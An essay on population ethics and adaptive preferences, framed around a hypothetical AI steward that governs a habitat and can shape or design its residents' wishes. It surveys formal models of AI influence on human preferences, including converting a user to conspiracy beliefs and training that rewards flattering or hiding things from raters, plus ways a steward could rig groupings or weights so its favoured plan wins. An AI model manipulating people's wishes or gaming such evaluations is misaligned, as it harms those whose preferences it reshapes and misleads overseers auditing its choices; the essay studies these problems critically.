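Spencer's own repair, stable actualism, requires that both the people who actually exist and the people who would exist if the agent chose a plan rank that plan first or equal first. If any plans meet both conditions, those plans and no others are permissible. Spencer defends this with the general principle that a fact cannot make an act permissible if the fact would no longer hold once the agent did it. He draws an analogy with belief. The evidence may suggest that I would make a good politician, but if believing so is a sign that I would make a bad one, the evidence does not entitle me to believe it.

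Stable actualism forbids creating Misery whatever the agent does, and it removes permissions that vanish when someone acts on them. It keeps permissions that exist only when someone acts on them, which a steward can create. In one of Spencer's examples, a woman can move to Town or to Glad City. If she moves to Glad City, she will come to prefer it, and if she moves to Town, she will be indifferent. Suppose a move is permissible as long as it satisfies her actual preferences at least as well as the alternative. Then moving to Glad City is permissible whatever she does, while moving to Town is permissible only if she does it. Spencer admits that none of his examples is irresistible, but on this view, no one can fault a place that makes its residents love it. In the habitat, stable actualism gives the same verdicts as strong actualism.

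Spencer accepts a similar result about who should exist. Lesserjoy would have a happy life with bouts of misery, and Joy would have a happier one. Under stable actualism, someone choosing between them is obliged to create whichever one she does create. One of his reasons for accepting this is that a person who creates Lesserjoy should be glad afterwards that she did, and it would be odd for her to be rightly glad of an act she had known was impermissible. But Harman's teenage mother seems to be in that position, since she can reasonably be glad of her child and still accept that she should have waited.

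His other reason is harder to answer. If it is permissible not to create Joy, and permissible to create Lesserjoy, it is puzzling that doing both at once would be wrong. Perhaps the duty is conditional. Nobody has to settle the habitat, but a steward that does settle it may have to choose people whose lives will go well.

Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that the strong, weak and stable versions of actualism all fail to capture the asymmetry that makes the view attractive. In their example, Wilma has a welfare of 10 if she stays childless. If she has a daughter, Pebbles, without first getting treated for a genetic disease, Wilma's welfare rises to 12 and Pebbles has a miserable life at −1. If Wilma gets treated first, her welfare falls to 2 and Pebbles has a good life at 10.

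When Wilma stays childless, she is the only person who counts. She would have been better off with the miserable child, so staying childless is wrong. Having the miserable child is also wrong, because the cure would have given the two of them a combined well-being of 12 instead of 11. Wilma can avoid doing wrong only by making a great sacrifice to create a happy child, although the asymmetry was supposed to mean that nobody has to create happy people. Campbell and Kaczmarek construct two further versions of stable actualism that avoid this result, but both permit Wilma to create a person with a hellish life for a slight benefit to herself.

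A steward could fall into the same trap or exploit it. Suppose it could settle a moon with happy people at the present population's expense, but may leave the moon empty instead. If it adds a third option, settling the moon with miserable miners who would enrich the present population, leaving the moon empty can become wrong, even though the mining plan is also wrong. The steward would then have to settle the moon with happy people.

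### A rule that is worse for everyone it counts

Actualism can leave even the people it counts worse off, as Gustafsson (2024) shows in *The Need for Merely Possible People*. His case has two stages and two people, Alice and Bob, of whom only Alice is certain to exist. For a steward, Alice could stand for the present population and Bob for a colony the steward might found. The steward first decides whether to found the colony and later how to divide resources.

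| Choices | Alice's welfare | Bob's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Do not create Bob | 3 | Does not exist |
| Create Bob, then favor Bob | 2 | 5 |
| Create Bob, then favor Alice | 4 | 1 |

The agent can predict its later choice but cannot control it in advance. If it creates Bob, both people will exist and both will count. It would then favor Bob, because that gives a total of 7, while favoring Alice gives 5. At the first stage, it therefore foresees that Alice will get 2 if it creates Bob and 3 if it does not. If it does not create him, Alice is the only actual person, and the decision is right under the rule because she gets more.

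Yet Alice would have had 4 if the agent had made the opposite choice at both stages. Since she is the only person who counts, the rule prescribes choices that are worse for everyone who counts than the opposite choices.

An actualist could object that Bob would have existed and counted if the agent had created him. Gustafsson replies that the agent does not create Bob, so his interests are irrelevant under the actualist's own rule. He also gives a second case, to which the objection does not apply. Without Bob, Alice has 2. If the agent takes the first step towards creating Bob, it can then either complete the process, which gives Alice 1 and Bob 7, or stop, which leaves Alice alone with 3. An actualist who adds up welfare would complete it, for a total of 8. Foreseeing this, the agent never takes the first step, and Alice ends up with 2 when she could have had 3. Nobody else exists in either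 of those outcomes, so following the rule is worse for everyone.

The steward could not solve the problem in the first case by binding its later self. Gustafsson notes that if it could choose among all three outcomes at once, the result would be ordinary normative variance, in which what is permissible depends on what is chosen. If the steward chose not to create Bob, the only permissible plan would be to create him and favor Alice, but if it created Bob in order to favor Alice, Bob would count and the only permissible plan would be to favor him. The steward could therefore comply with the rule only by creating Bob and favoring him, which is the worst outcome for Alice.

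Having the agent plan on the best later choice it could make, rather than the one it would make, doesn't help either. The agent would then create Bob, planning to favor Alice, but under the rule it would favor Bob at the second stage, leaving Alice with 2 instead of 3.

### Everyone who might exist

If the trouble comes from leaving out people who never exist, the steward could include them. One such rule averages the scores of every group that would exist under at least one available plan. The three resident groups give Open an average of 55, Driven 46.7 and Content 44.3. Content gets 98 from its own residents, but the 25 and 10 from the other two groups lower its average. Open has the highest average whichever plan the steward adopts, so the steward chooses Open.

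Suppose the steward notices a fourth plan, which differs from Content only in which placid embryos it selects. It would produce different people with almost the same wishes, and they would give Open a score of 40, Content 95 and Driven 15.

| Groups included in the average | Open | Content | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three resident groups | 55 | 44.3 | 46.7 |
| With the fourth group | 51.25 | 57 | 38.75 |

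Content now beats Open, even though nobody has changed their mind and the new plan offers no new way of life. The fourth plan will not put Open back ahead, since people will presumably score it much as they score Content.

The winner thus depends on how someone lists the possible groups. If Open and Driven residents share the remaining weight equally, Content wins when groups with Content's wishes hold more than about 44 percent of the total. A steward that wanted Content to win could divide placid populations into many groups and lump the others together. Even an honest steward would have trouble listing the groups, because there is no obvious fact about how many plans there are. A different embryo, a different teacher or a meeting a month later might each count as a separate plan with its own residents.

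Counting people instead of groups does not help, because the steward also controls how many people each plan would produce. If Content produced 5,000 residents while Open and Driven produced 1,000 each, the average over all 7,000 possible residents would be 75 for Content and about 46 for Open.

Merging near-duplicate groups works better. If the two placid groups share a single vote, Content's average falls to about 43.8, and Open wins again with 55. But the steward must then decide how alike two groups must be to share a vote, and will have no neutral way to do so. If another population is placid but musical and gives Content a score of 80, whether it gets its own vote could decide the outcome.

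If each group is weighted by how likely it is to exist, the weights depend on what the steward is going to do. Once the steward is nearly certain to adopt Content, Content residents have nearly all the weight, and the rule becomes a version of actualism.

Digital minds make the listing problem much worse. If a steward can design minds that want fourteen stars or the press of a red button, it can also design one mind that loves any given plan and another that hates it. An average over all such minds would mostly depend on which designs someone had thought to include.

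Possible people could also have a more limited say. Pummer (2024) holds in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that nobody can complain about never having been created. So no one has a duty to create Eve just because she would have sixty happy years. Zeke, whose sixty years would contain nothing but suffering, would have a complaint if someone created him, and that is enough to make creating him wrong. Pummer also counts the suffering within good lives. Amy's life would be well worth living, with sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, but the six months are still a reason against creating her.

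This gives Pummer an answer to the non-identity problem, since it can require people to create those who would suffer less instead of different people who would suffer more. It also limits what a steward can gain by adding delighted possible people to the list, because no number of them creates a duty to bring them into existence. But placid people may suffer very little. If ambition brings the Driven residents years of frustration, their suffering is a reason to choose Content over Driven, and Content might be preferable to Open for the same reason.

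### Whoever the descendants turn out to be

Hare rejects the idea that only actual people's interests matter. In his summary of *Voices From Another World*, he says that whether a choice is right can sometimes depend on how someone else would have fared in your place, even someone who never comes to exist. He develops this idea by distinguishing caring about people *de re*, as particular individuals, from caring about them *de dicto*, as whoever fits a description such as "my child" or "the descendants".

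*Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (Räsänen, 2023) retells Hare's example of Tess, a state safety officer who gets drivers to wear seat belts. Injuries in accidents become less severe the following year. A critic points out that accidents depend on split-second timing. If Tess had banned seat belts, most of that year's victims would have left home a few seconds earlier and never crashed, so she has made things worse for those particular people. Hare answers that she has still done her job well, because it was to make things better for the accident victims, whoever they turned out to be.

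A steward could understand its duty to its descendants in the same way, as a duty to choose the plan under which the descendants, whoever they are, fare best. By this *de dicto* rule, Parfit's Depletion is worse than Conservation because the descendants have worse lives under it, and it does not matter that they are different people. The housing grant and the choice between embryos can be judged in the same way. But when the plans produce different numbers of people, the rule does not settle whether a thousand good lives are better than five thousand slightly worse ones. Parfit's own proposal for Same Number Choices does not settle that either.

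It also doesn't say what faring well is. If the steward measures faring well by approval, it is again maximizing self-approval and chooses Content. Hare's example avoids this problem because everybody knows what counts as a severe injury, and Tess cannot make injuries less severe by changing what the victims think of them.

David Boonin, whose criticism Räsänen discusses, finds a further ambiguity in Tess's job. She might be trying to ensure that the victims are harmed less than other victims would have been, or that they end up healthier than other victims would have been. Boonin thinks only the first is plausible, since Tess would not be doing her job if she merely redirected accidents towards healthier people. But the children in non-identity cases are not harmed more than other children would have been, so they are worse off only by the second standard.

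Boonin illustrates the danger of the second standard with a new doctor who has twice as many prospective patients as she can accept. If her duty is to make "my patients" as healthy as possible, she should turn away the sick. A steward that chooses which descendants will exist is in much the same position, since it could raise their average welfare either by repairing the habitat's air supply or by selecting people who don't mind bad air.

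Räsänen defends the second standard with a case in which Lisa must send infected water to one of two districts. Illness would lower the victims' health scores from 100 to 90 in the wealthy district, or from 80 to 75 in the poor one. He thinks she should send it to the wealthy district, although the loss there is greater, because the victims will end up healthier. The case isn't decisive, since someone who only wanted to spare the people already worse off would make the same choice. Räsänen adds that the doctor is handing out benefits, whereas Lisa is protecting people from harm, and he thinks that creating a child is more like Lisa's case. Even if he is right, Lisa can compare the outcomes only because she has a scale of health that doesn't depend on the victims' attitudes.

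Hare later argued for this kind of impartial concern from minimal premises. According to *The Limits of Kindness*, a review of his 2013 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he imagines a sequence of possible worlds in which one person gradually morphs into another, becoming slightly better off at each step. A minimally benevolent observer prefers each world to the one before. If rational preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers B to A and C to B must prefer C to A), she must also prefer the last world to the first, even though a different person lives in it. The reviewer doubts that such weak premises can support so strong a conclusion, and tests the argument on a sequence that leads from the reader's own baby to a slightly better-off child who might have existed instead.

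A steward that edits minds could carry out something like this sequence by starting from the archived scan of the restless woman and making a thousand small edits. Each edit would produce a file whose owner would be a little more satisfied with watching the instruments. If satisfaction is the measure of being better off, Hare's argument supports every edit, and the steward ends with the contented solitary. If being better off also requires friendship or a varied life, many of the same edits make things worse, and a benevolent steward would stop early or never begin. To apply the argument, the steward needs an account of a good life that does not come from the people it is designing, such as a minimum level of welfare or capability.

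## Comparing plans that change what people want

If people disagree about what makes a life good, a steward may hope to compare plans by people's wishes alone, with a fixed rule for combining their wishes at different times. The economist von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks such a rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed. A steward would know a lot about how its plans change people's wishes, so formal methods that use this knowledge might suit it.

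### Rewards that change

Computer scientists often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. Each step earns a reward, and the AI looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total. In the standard version, the way of scoring steps never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

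- S, the states the world can be in
- Θ, the cognitive states a person can be in, including her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates what the AI does
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the AI's action
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ in Θ

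R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score a person in cognitive state θ would give the step from s to s′ by action a. From θ, she can also score steps that happen while she is in another cognitive state, just as present people can score life under Content. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all five parts, so any remaining difficulty comes from the changing wishes, not from ignorance.

In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. At the next step, Bob will be a believer if it does and his original self if it doesn't.

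| Who gives the score | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI scores each step by the wishes Bob has at that step, and he starts out as his original self. Doing nothing for H steps scores 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 at the first step, when he still has his original wishes, and 100 at every later one, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, 20 to 0, but converting him scores higher over three, 100 to 30, and over ten, 800 to 100.

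Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, predictable transitions and an irreversible change. If people's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, this way of scoring favors causing the change, provided the AI plans far enough ahead. A steward that plans for centuries probably does. In the habitat, suppose present people score the first period and n generations of residents then score one period each. Open's total is 70 + 75n and Content's is 20 + 98n. Open leads by 220 to 216 after two generations, but Content leads by 314 to 295 after three.

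The AI could instead score every step by Bob's initial wishes. It would then leave the original Bob alone, and a steward that used present people's wishes in the same way would choose Open. But if Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his wishes, it will keep him one. If he somehow recovers, the AI will convert him again, because it still scores every step by his initial wishes. Asking him again from time to time may not help, since a believer who never has a chance to recover will keep giving the same answer.

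No policy is best by both sets of wishes, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. A defender of the first method could reply that converting Bob is best if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding the numbers assumes a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which is hard to establish. Letting the original Bob object more strongly the longer he would remain a believer does not help either, because the converted Bob could raise his own figures in response, and both would keep raising them forever.

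A good conversion and a bad one can also have the same numbers. Diana is on the couch, tired and scrolling through her phone, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her case the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, yet a rule based only on the formal structure must treat the two cases alike. A steward using such a rule could not tell whether Content is more like exercise or a conspiracy theory.

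### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight views on whose evaluation the AI should maximize. The table applies each view to Bob, assuming that the AI starts with his original self and plans at least three steps ahead where the view allows it.

| Notion | Wishes that score each step | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Convert him |
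| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Convert him |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step if the AI had done nothing | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the AI may not alter how his wishes develop | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, and the AI looks only one step ahead | Do nothing |
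| Privileged reward | One set of wishes that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have, each with a veto over anything worse than doing nothing | Do nothing |

Six of the eight can leave the original Bob alone, but each of the six has its own problems. Final reward gives the AI even more freedom than real-time reward, because Bob's earlier wishes don't count at all. It favors converting him even over a single step, by 100 to 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, because people rate answers after reading them, so training can reward a chatbot for flattering its readers or hiding things from them.

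Maximizing initial reward can lock people into their initial wishes, as it does when Bob starts out as a believer, but it can also drive them away from those wishes. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. An AI that maximizes his initial reward gets him to become one. He then hates the life and loses 10 points per step by his new wishes, but the AI keeps him a poet.

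Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by letting the standard develop as it would have without the AI. But this means the AI can't help people want better things than they would have wanted anyway. The AI also still makes Derek a poet, because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding the AI to change how anyone's wishes develop, but a tutor or a therapist could hardly work under that restriction. In most of the paper's examples, the restriction leaves the AI with nothing to do.

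A myopic AI cannot plan to benefit later from changing what people want, but it can still change their wants as a side effect. Clickbait, for example, raises a reader's reward now but leaves her disillusioned with later recommendations. An AI that planned further ahead would foresee that disillusionment and avoid causing it. A short planning horizon is also a serious handicap for a governing AI, which may need to build a reservoir that takes thirty years to fill.

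Privileged reward works if somebody has picked the right wishes, but it provides no way to pick them. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as a privileged-reward method. Derek's case shows that satisfying the chosen wishes can still require making a person reject them.

ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, first limits the AI to policies that are unambiguously desirable, meaning that every reward function the person could come to have rates them at least as highly as doing nothing. From these, the AI must choose a Pareto efficient policy, meaning that no other policy in the set is better by at least one reward function and worse by none. This permits influence when all the person's possible selves agree on it. Often they agree on very little, in which case the AI does nothing for Diana as well as for Bob.

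ParetoUD can also approve influence that looks harmful. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Charlie would rather drink two units than one whether his target is two, three or four, so ParetoUD recommends frightening him. He would have a reward of −1 if left alone, but he has −5 once frightened, because he worries and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues mark this verdict as hard to assess. ParetoUD seems to go wrong because it holds Charlie's wishes fixed while comparing the two policies. Each version of him is equally anxious under both, so the comparison doesn't count the anxiety that the AI causes.

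In the habitat, ParetoUD would keep whichever plan was already in place. Suppose the steward has already adopted Driven, so doing nothing means keeping it. Present people, Open residents and Content residents would all welcome a change to Open, but Driven residents prefer Driven by 65 to 50 and veto the change. If the steward has adopted Content instead, its residents prefer Content to Open by 98 to 40 and veto the same change. An auditor who applies the rule a century after the steward chose Content will therefore find that Content must stay.

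### Improvements that never come back

Von Weizsäcker wants to do welfare economics without assuming fixed preferences, and he claims this is possible if and only if preferences are adaptive. He calls preferences adaptive if people tend to value what they have more highly, relative to the alternatives, than they would if they had something else. Suppose a woman who is used to living in Berlin would rather live in Paris. Her preferences are adaptive if she still prefers Paris after she has moved there and got used to it.

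This sense is much narrower than the one that applies to Elster's fox and Sen's labourer. It does not require that anyone has lost hope, is poor, or is unaware of having changed, and it does not suggest that the preference is flawed. It even includes preferences that never change. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker notes a close relation to Elster's usage, since in both senses people discount what they do not have. But his claim that adaptive preferences make welfare economics possible is not a reply to Sen's worry that contented people may be badly off.

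Von Weizsäcker compares two ways of living by asking whether a person could get from one to the other through steps she would welcome. An improvement sequence is a series of baskets of goods in which she prefers each basket to the one before, judging by the tastes the earlier basket gave her. If such a sequence could lead back to its starting point, improvement would mean very little. Milo, the schoolboy who is never content where he is, could go back and forth forever and welcome every move. Von Weizsäcker calls such tastes "anti-adaptive".

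Adaptive preferences alone do not rule out cycles. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three baskets, which might be three places to live:

| Place she is used to | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

After each move, the person still prefers the new place to the one she left, so her preferences are adaptive. Yet a steward could move her from A to B to C and back to A with her agreement at every step.

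His two main theorems say what else is needed to rule out such cycles, and what follows once they are gone.

1. If preferences are adaptive, continuous, non-satiated and regular, no improvement sequence returns to its starting point.
2. Suppose that preferences are continuous and non-satiated, that no improvement sequence returns to its starting point, and that a person's eventual consumption on a constant budget does not depend on her initial tastes. Then there is a fixed function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. It also follows that her preferences are adaptive.

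Continuity means that a tiny change in the baskets or in a person's tastes never reverses a definite preference. Non-satiation means that more of everything is better. Regularity concerns indifference curves, which join baskets that a person finds equally good. With two goods, if curves for two different sets of tastes pass through the same basket, they either coincide or meet only there. With more than two goods, von Weizsäcker adds the condition that whenever a person can improve her situation by going from x to y to z, some mixture of x and z must also work as the intermediate step. The first theorem does not apply to the example with three places because there are no intermediate options between them.

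Von Weizsäcker proves these results for a simplified model in which a person's tastes depend only on what she consumed in the previous period. The second theorem carries over to continuous time. To extend the first, he also assumes that a person's well-being does not fall while she gets used to a constant basket.

The idea behind the first theorem is easiest to see if we assume that utility can be compared across tastes and that a person gets the most utility from a basket once she is used to it. Each step in a sequence then raises her utility, and getting used to the new basket cannot lower it. She therefore ends with more utility than she started with, so she cannot have returned to where she began.

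An example with invented figures, in the style of his two-good model, shows a sequence that cannot return to its starting point. A man measures his dissatisfaction with a month as w/c + 1/b, where c is the number of concerts he attends, b is the number of books he reads, and w is the ratio of concerts to books he is used to.

- He is used to one concert and four books, so w is 0.25 and his dissatisfaction is 0.5. Five concerts and two books would raise it to 0.55, so he refuses that change. Two concerts and three books would lower it to about 0.46, so he accepts.
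- Once he is used to two concerts and three books, w is about 0.67 and his dissatisfaction is about 0.67. Five concerts and two books would now lower it to about 0.63, so he accepts the change he refused before.
- Once he is used to that, w is 2.5 and his dissatisfaction is 1. Going back to one concert and four books would raise it to 2.75, so he refuses.

His dissatisfaction is not comparable between stages, because w has changed. But V, here the number of concerts times the number of books, rises from 4 to 6 to 10. With this formula, he accepts a change only if it raises V, so no series of changes he accepts can return him to the start.

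A steward could use V to rank ways of living even though tastes change, but V shows only where accepted steps can lead. Suppose many plans lie between Open and Content, and each generation slightly prefers a plan that makes the next generation a little more placid. If no sequence of accepted steps leads back, V ranks Content above Open. The present people's score of 20 would count for no more than the man's initial refusal of five concerts.

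The step from "reachable" to "better" depends on von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom, the assumption that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, as long as they expect that such sequences never lead back to the start. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on a companion article, finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy playing the piano, but less so for alcohol and tobacco, where the habit also strengthens the taste. He also points out that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference, since it has people choose between whole sequences of baskets, while elsewhere in the theory they choose between individual baskets.

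Vanberg's more serious worry is coercion. If V shows what is truly better for the man in the example, he was wrong to refuse five concerts and two books at the start, and a planner might feel entitled to impose them at once. Vanberg contrasts this view, that policy should serve a person's true interests, with the view that the person should be allowed to choose, which requires no single correct ranking, whether or not preferences are adaptive. He suspects that von Weizsäcker's own commitment to liberty points towards the second view.

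Part of von Weizsäcker's own argument comes close to the circularity an auditor looks for. He counts it as a strength of markets that entrepreneurs can introduce products that most people would have voted against but come to approve of once they are used to them. That may be harmless when a product can fail and customers can go elsewhere. But a steward without rivals could defend almost any unpopular plan by claiming that people will approve of it once they are used to it.

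### Weighing a person's different selves

Pettigrew holds that a person's present self chooses on behalf of all their past, present and future selves. On this view, the person should therefore judge each possible life by a weighted sum of the values that their selves in that life would place on it.

The man whom the government nudges into adopting at first values life without children at 12 and life as a parent at 8. After adopting, he would value them at 4 and 128. If his present self has a weight of ¾ and his future self ¼, life as a parent scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Life without children scores 12, because his values would not change if he never adopted. The unhappy parent values parenthood at 128 before he adopts and at 12 afterwards. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 for him, and staying as he is scores 120.

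The second verdict fixes the problem with asking people whether they prefer parenthood both before and after adopting. The first verdict is less comfortable because it approves of the nudge that had seemed illegitimate. Pettigrew proposes that a nudge is legitimate if the weighted sums favor it both before and after. Adoption will make him value parenthood so highly that his future self needs a weight of only a little over one thirtieth to outweigh his present reluctance. A steward that can make its descendants value their lives at 128 could exploit this.

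In Pettigrew's account, the person choosing sets the weights, within limits. She must normally give some weight to each of her selves, though not to one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to future selves whom the decision will affect most. Beyond that, she is free to favor the selves she identifies with. She does not have to consider what weights her other selves would have chosen.

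That freedom seems reasonable for someone planning her own life, but if the steward sets the weights for a whole population, it can decide which plan wins. If it treats present people and residents as earlier and later selves of one civilization and gives residents a quarter of the weight, Open scores 71.25 and Content 39.5. Content wins once residents have more than about 68 percent of the weight, as they would if present people and each of three generations of residents counted equally.

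A steward leaving the weights to its citizens would have to find out what those weights were. Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say, how they have chosen in the past, and how closely they identify with their future selves. But he admits that people often haven't set any weights. Many savers, for example, have never considered how much their retired selves should count. A steward that asks them to decide could influence their answer by how it describes those later selves.

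Pettigrew assumes that the weights within each possible life add up to 1, which is harmless when every option contains the same number of selves. When the numbers differ, he says, the assumption becomes doubtful for the same reason as average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare and so implies that adding people with good lives can make things worse if it lowers the average. But if the weights do not have to add up to 1, a steward could raise a plan's score by adding more people who approve of it.

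### No credit for created wishes

Under the philosopher Christoph Fehige's view, called antifrustrationism, a plan would get no credit for creating people who approve of it. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied wish is no better than no wish at all, and that what matters is avoiding unsatisfied wishes. People have a claim to see their existing wishes satisfied, but nobody has to create new wishes in order to satisfy them.

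The view handles some kinds of manipulation well. A steward gets no credit for creating a million minds that want at least fourteen stars to exist, because satisfying them is no better than never having made them. The steward also gains nothing by increasing the population of Content from 1,000 to 5,000. The extra residents would greatly raise total approval, but on this view they only add chances for frustration.

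Minimizing frustration still favors Content. If each resident's frustration is the gap between her approval and 100, the average is 25 under Open, 2 under Content and 35 under Driven. Each plan has 1,000 residents, so the totals rank the plans in the same order. A plan earns no credit for satisfying its residents on this measure, but Content does best because its placid residents are so easy to satisfy that they have almost no frustration to count. The Driven residents' ambitions count only as a source of frustration.

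Counting present people delays this result. Their frustration would be 30 under Open and 80 under Content. If the groups are the same size, Open has less total frustration per head after one generation of residents (55 compared with 82) and after two (80 compared with 84). After three generations, Content has less (86 compared with 105).

Creating no one does better still. An empty habitat adds no frustrated residents, whereas even Content adds 2 points for each resident. Present people might want someone to live there, and their disappointment would count, but leaving the habitat empty would still be better if they disliked that no more than they dislike Content. A strong wish for descendants could change the result, though a steward that shapes wishes could weaken that wish too. On Fehige's view, removing a wish does as much good as satisfying it, unless the person has another wish to keep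 it.

### Plans that replace people

Von Weizsäcker's method requires the same person to be used to one basket, accept the next, and then get used to that one. A steward could describe a society as accepting each step, but if a step replaces the society's members, those who accepted it don't live to get used to the result, and their replacements have never known anything else. Pettigrew's method also needs a continuing person, because the present self should give weight to later selves on the grounds that they are parts of the same person. Pettigrew compares a person's selves to the members of a group whose leader decides for them all. This comparison suggests a version for whole populations, but it gives no guidance when the decision also determines who the members are.

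Carroll and colleagues also write about a single person, though they think their model could be adapted to the combined preferences of a changing society. Real-time and final reward only need someone to give a score at the relevant time, so a steward could apply them to a population it had replaced, and both would favor Content in the long run. A steward could also apply initial reward, using present people's scores. Natural shifts reward and the constrained version are harder to adapt because they compare a person's wishes with those she would have had if the AI had done nothing, and someone the AI brought into existence would have had none. A steward could instead compare the pattern of wishes across the whole population. But if it then replaced every citizen with a stranger who had the same wishes, the comparison would show no influence.

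ParetoUD could give a veto to everyone who might exist, but it would then face the problem of listing possible people. If the steward could design, for each plan, a mind that hated it, every plan would be vetoed and the steward could never do anything. Fehige's view counts frustrated wishes in whoever exists, so it does not need a continuing person.

The uploaded woman who watches the instruments used to want company. Pettigrew's method normally gives that old wish some weight, but only if the edit is light enough for the restless woman in the scan to be her earlier self. After a deeper edit, the steward adds up only the contented woman's values, so it can get a better score by editing more.

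## Deciding when a wish may be discounted because of its origin

Most rules for combining wishes over time give a wish that the steward designed the same weight as any other. An auditor could instead screen wishes and give less weight to those with a suspect origin. If the Content residents' approval were given no weight, their score of 98 could no longer justify the plan that produced them. But the auditor needs a test that these residents' wishes fail and most other people's pass.

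Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences have proposed three main kinds of test. An auditor could run all of them on the same wish:

1. Trace how the wish formed, and ask whether the person stopped wanting something, without noticing, because she couldn't have it.
2. Look at what she wants, and ask whether getting it would leave her without something that every good life needs.
3. Tell her where the wish came from, give her time to think, and ask whether she still holds it.

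### How the wish formed

Suppose a clerk fails to win promotion and, without noticing the change, comes to think that managers lead dull lives. Her new view is adaptive by Elster's definition. As a check, he proposes that a person's ranking of two options should not reverse just because different options become available. If a vacancy alone would make the clerk want to be a manager again, her low opinion of the job was probably sour grapes.

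A test that discounts any wish formed by giving up an unattainable one also catches some harmless changes. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds drop the wish when they find they can't, and are probably better off. The test also misses people who never wanted more. A girl who has always eaten too little, and has never expected anything else, has not given up a wish for more food.

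Someone designed from the start to want little is the extreme case. A Content resident never wanted a wide choice of work, so she can't have stopped wanting it. Her ranking also wouldn't reverse if the steward offered her every career in Open. An Open resident ranks the two plans the other way, but she isn't an earlier version of the Content resident. Elster's test therefore detects less when a steward controls more completely what people want from the beginning.

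### What the wish is for

Nussbaum judges wishes by their content, against a list of central capabilities that she thinks everyone should have. She thinks the history of a wish cannot settle whether to trust it. The malnourished village women's wishes fail her test whether or not the women had ever wanted more food.

The philosopher Serene Khader gives a narrower test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She treats a preference as suspect if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that did not support flourishing, and might change if the person thought it over and lived in better conditions. She doesn't assume that people with such preferences can't choose for themselves. A woman who eats only after her husband and sons may have correctly judged that she would lose their support if she insisted on more.

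Judging a wish by its content can be unfair to people with unusual aims, such as a monk who damages his health by fasting. Nussbaum can answer that the monk needs only the chance to eat well, whether or not he takes it. That protects the monk, but the auditor still can't tell from it whether to discount his wish.

Whether a Content resident fails depends on how little she wants. If the steward raised her not to want friends, the auditor can object even though she has never missed them. If she has food, friends and work she likes, and just doesn't want to do anything else, her contentment may be consistent with basic flourishing.

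Khader's other conditions make it even harder to object. A comfortable habitat may support flourishing well enough, and a Content resident might never change her mind, however long she lived elsewhere. Khader was writing about humans, who she expects will move towards flourishing when they get the chance. A steward that designs minds could remove that tendency, and the more thoroughly it did so, the more clearly the resulting wishes would fall outside her definition.

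### Whether the wish survives the facts

The philosopher John Christman holds that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way it developed had she been paying attention, provided that nothing is distorting her reflection. Suppose a steward wanted everyone to live in cities and spent years showing people frightening films about farms. If a resident learns this, resents it and begins to doubt her dread of the countryside, the auditor has reason to suspect her wish to avoid living there.

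The test can also discount a good wish because of its bad history. A doctor may learn that she chose medicine because her mother terrified her with stories about poverty. She would have resisted if she had understood what was happening, but she may still be right to love her work.

The test can fail completely for a designed mind. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument imagined by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its makers give it a deep desire to plunge into the sun and send back data as it dissolves. Sun Probe knows that they made it this way, is delighted about it, and believes that it has freely chosen its mission. It passes the test because its makers designed its attitude to its origins along with the wish. Christman could object that something distorted its reflection, but Sun Probe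 has never had another way of reflecting to compare this one with.

The tests often disagree about the same person:

| Person | How the wish formed | What the wish is for | After learning the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who unknowingly lost interest in promotion | Suspect | Acceptable | Uncertain |
| Woman who has never had enough food or expected more | Acceptable | Suspect | Suspect if, like Nussbaum's villagers, she then demands more |
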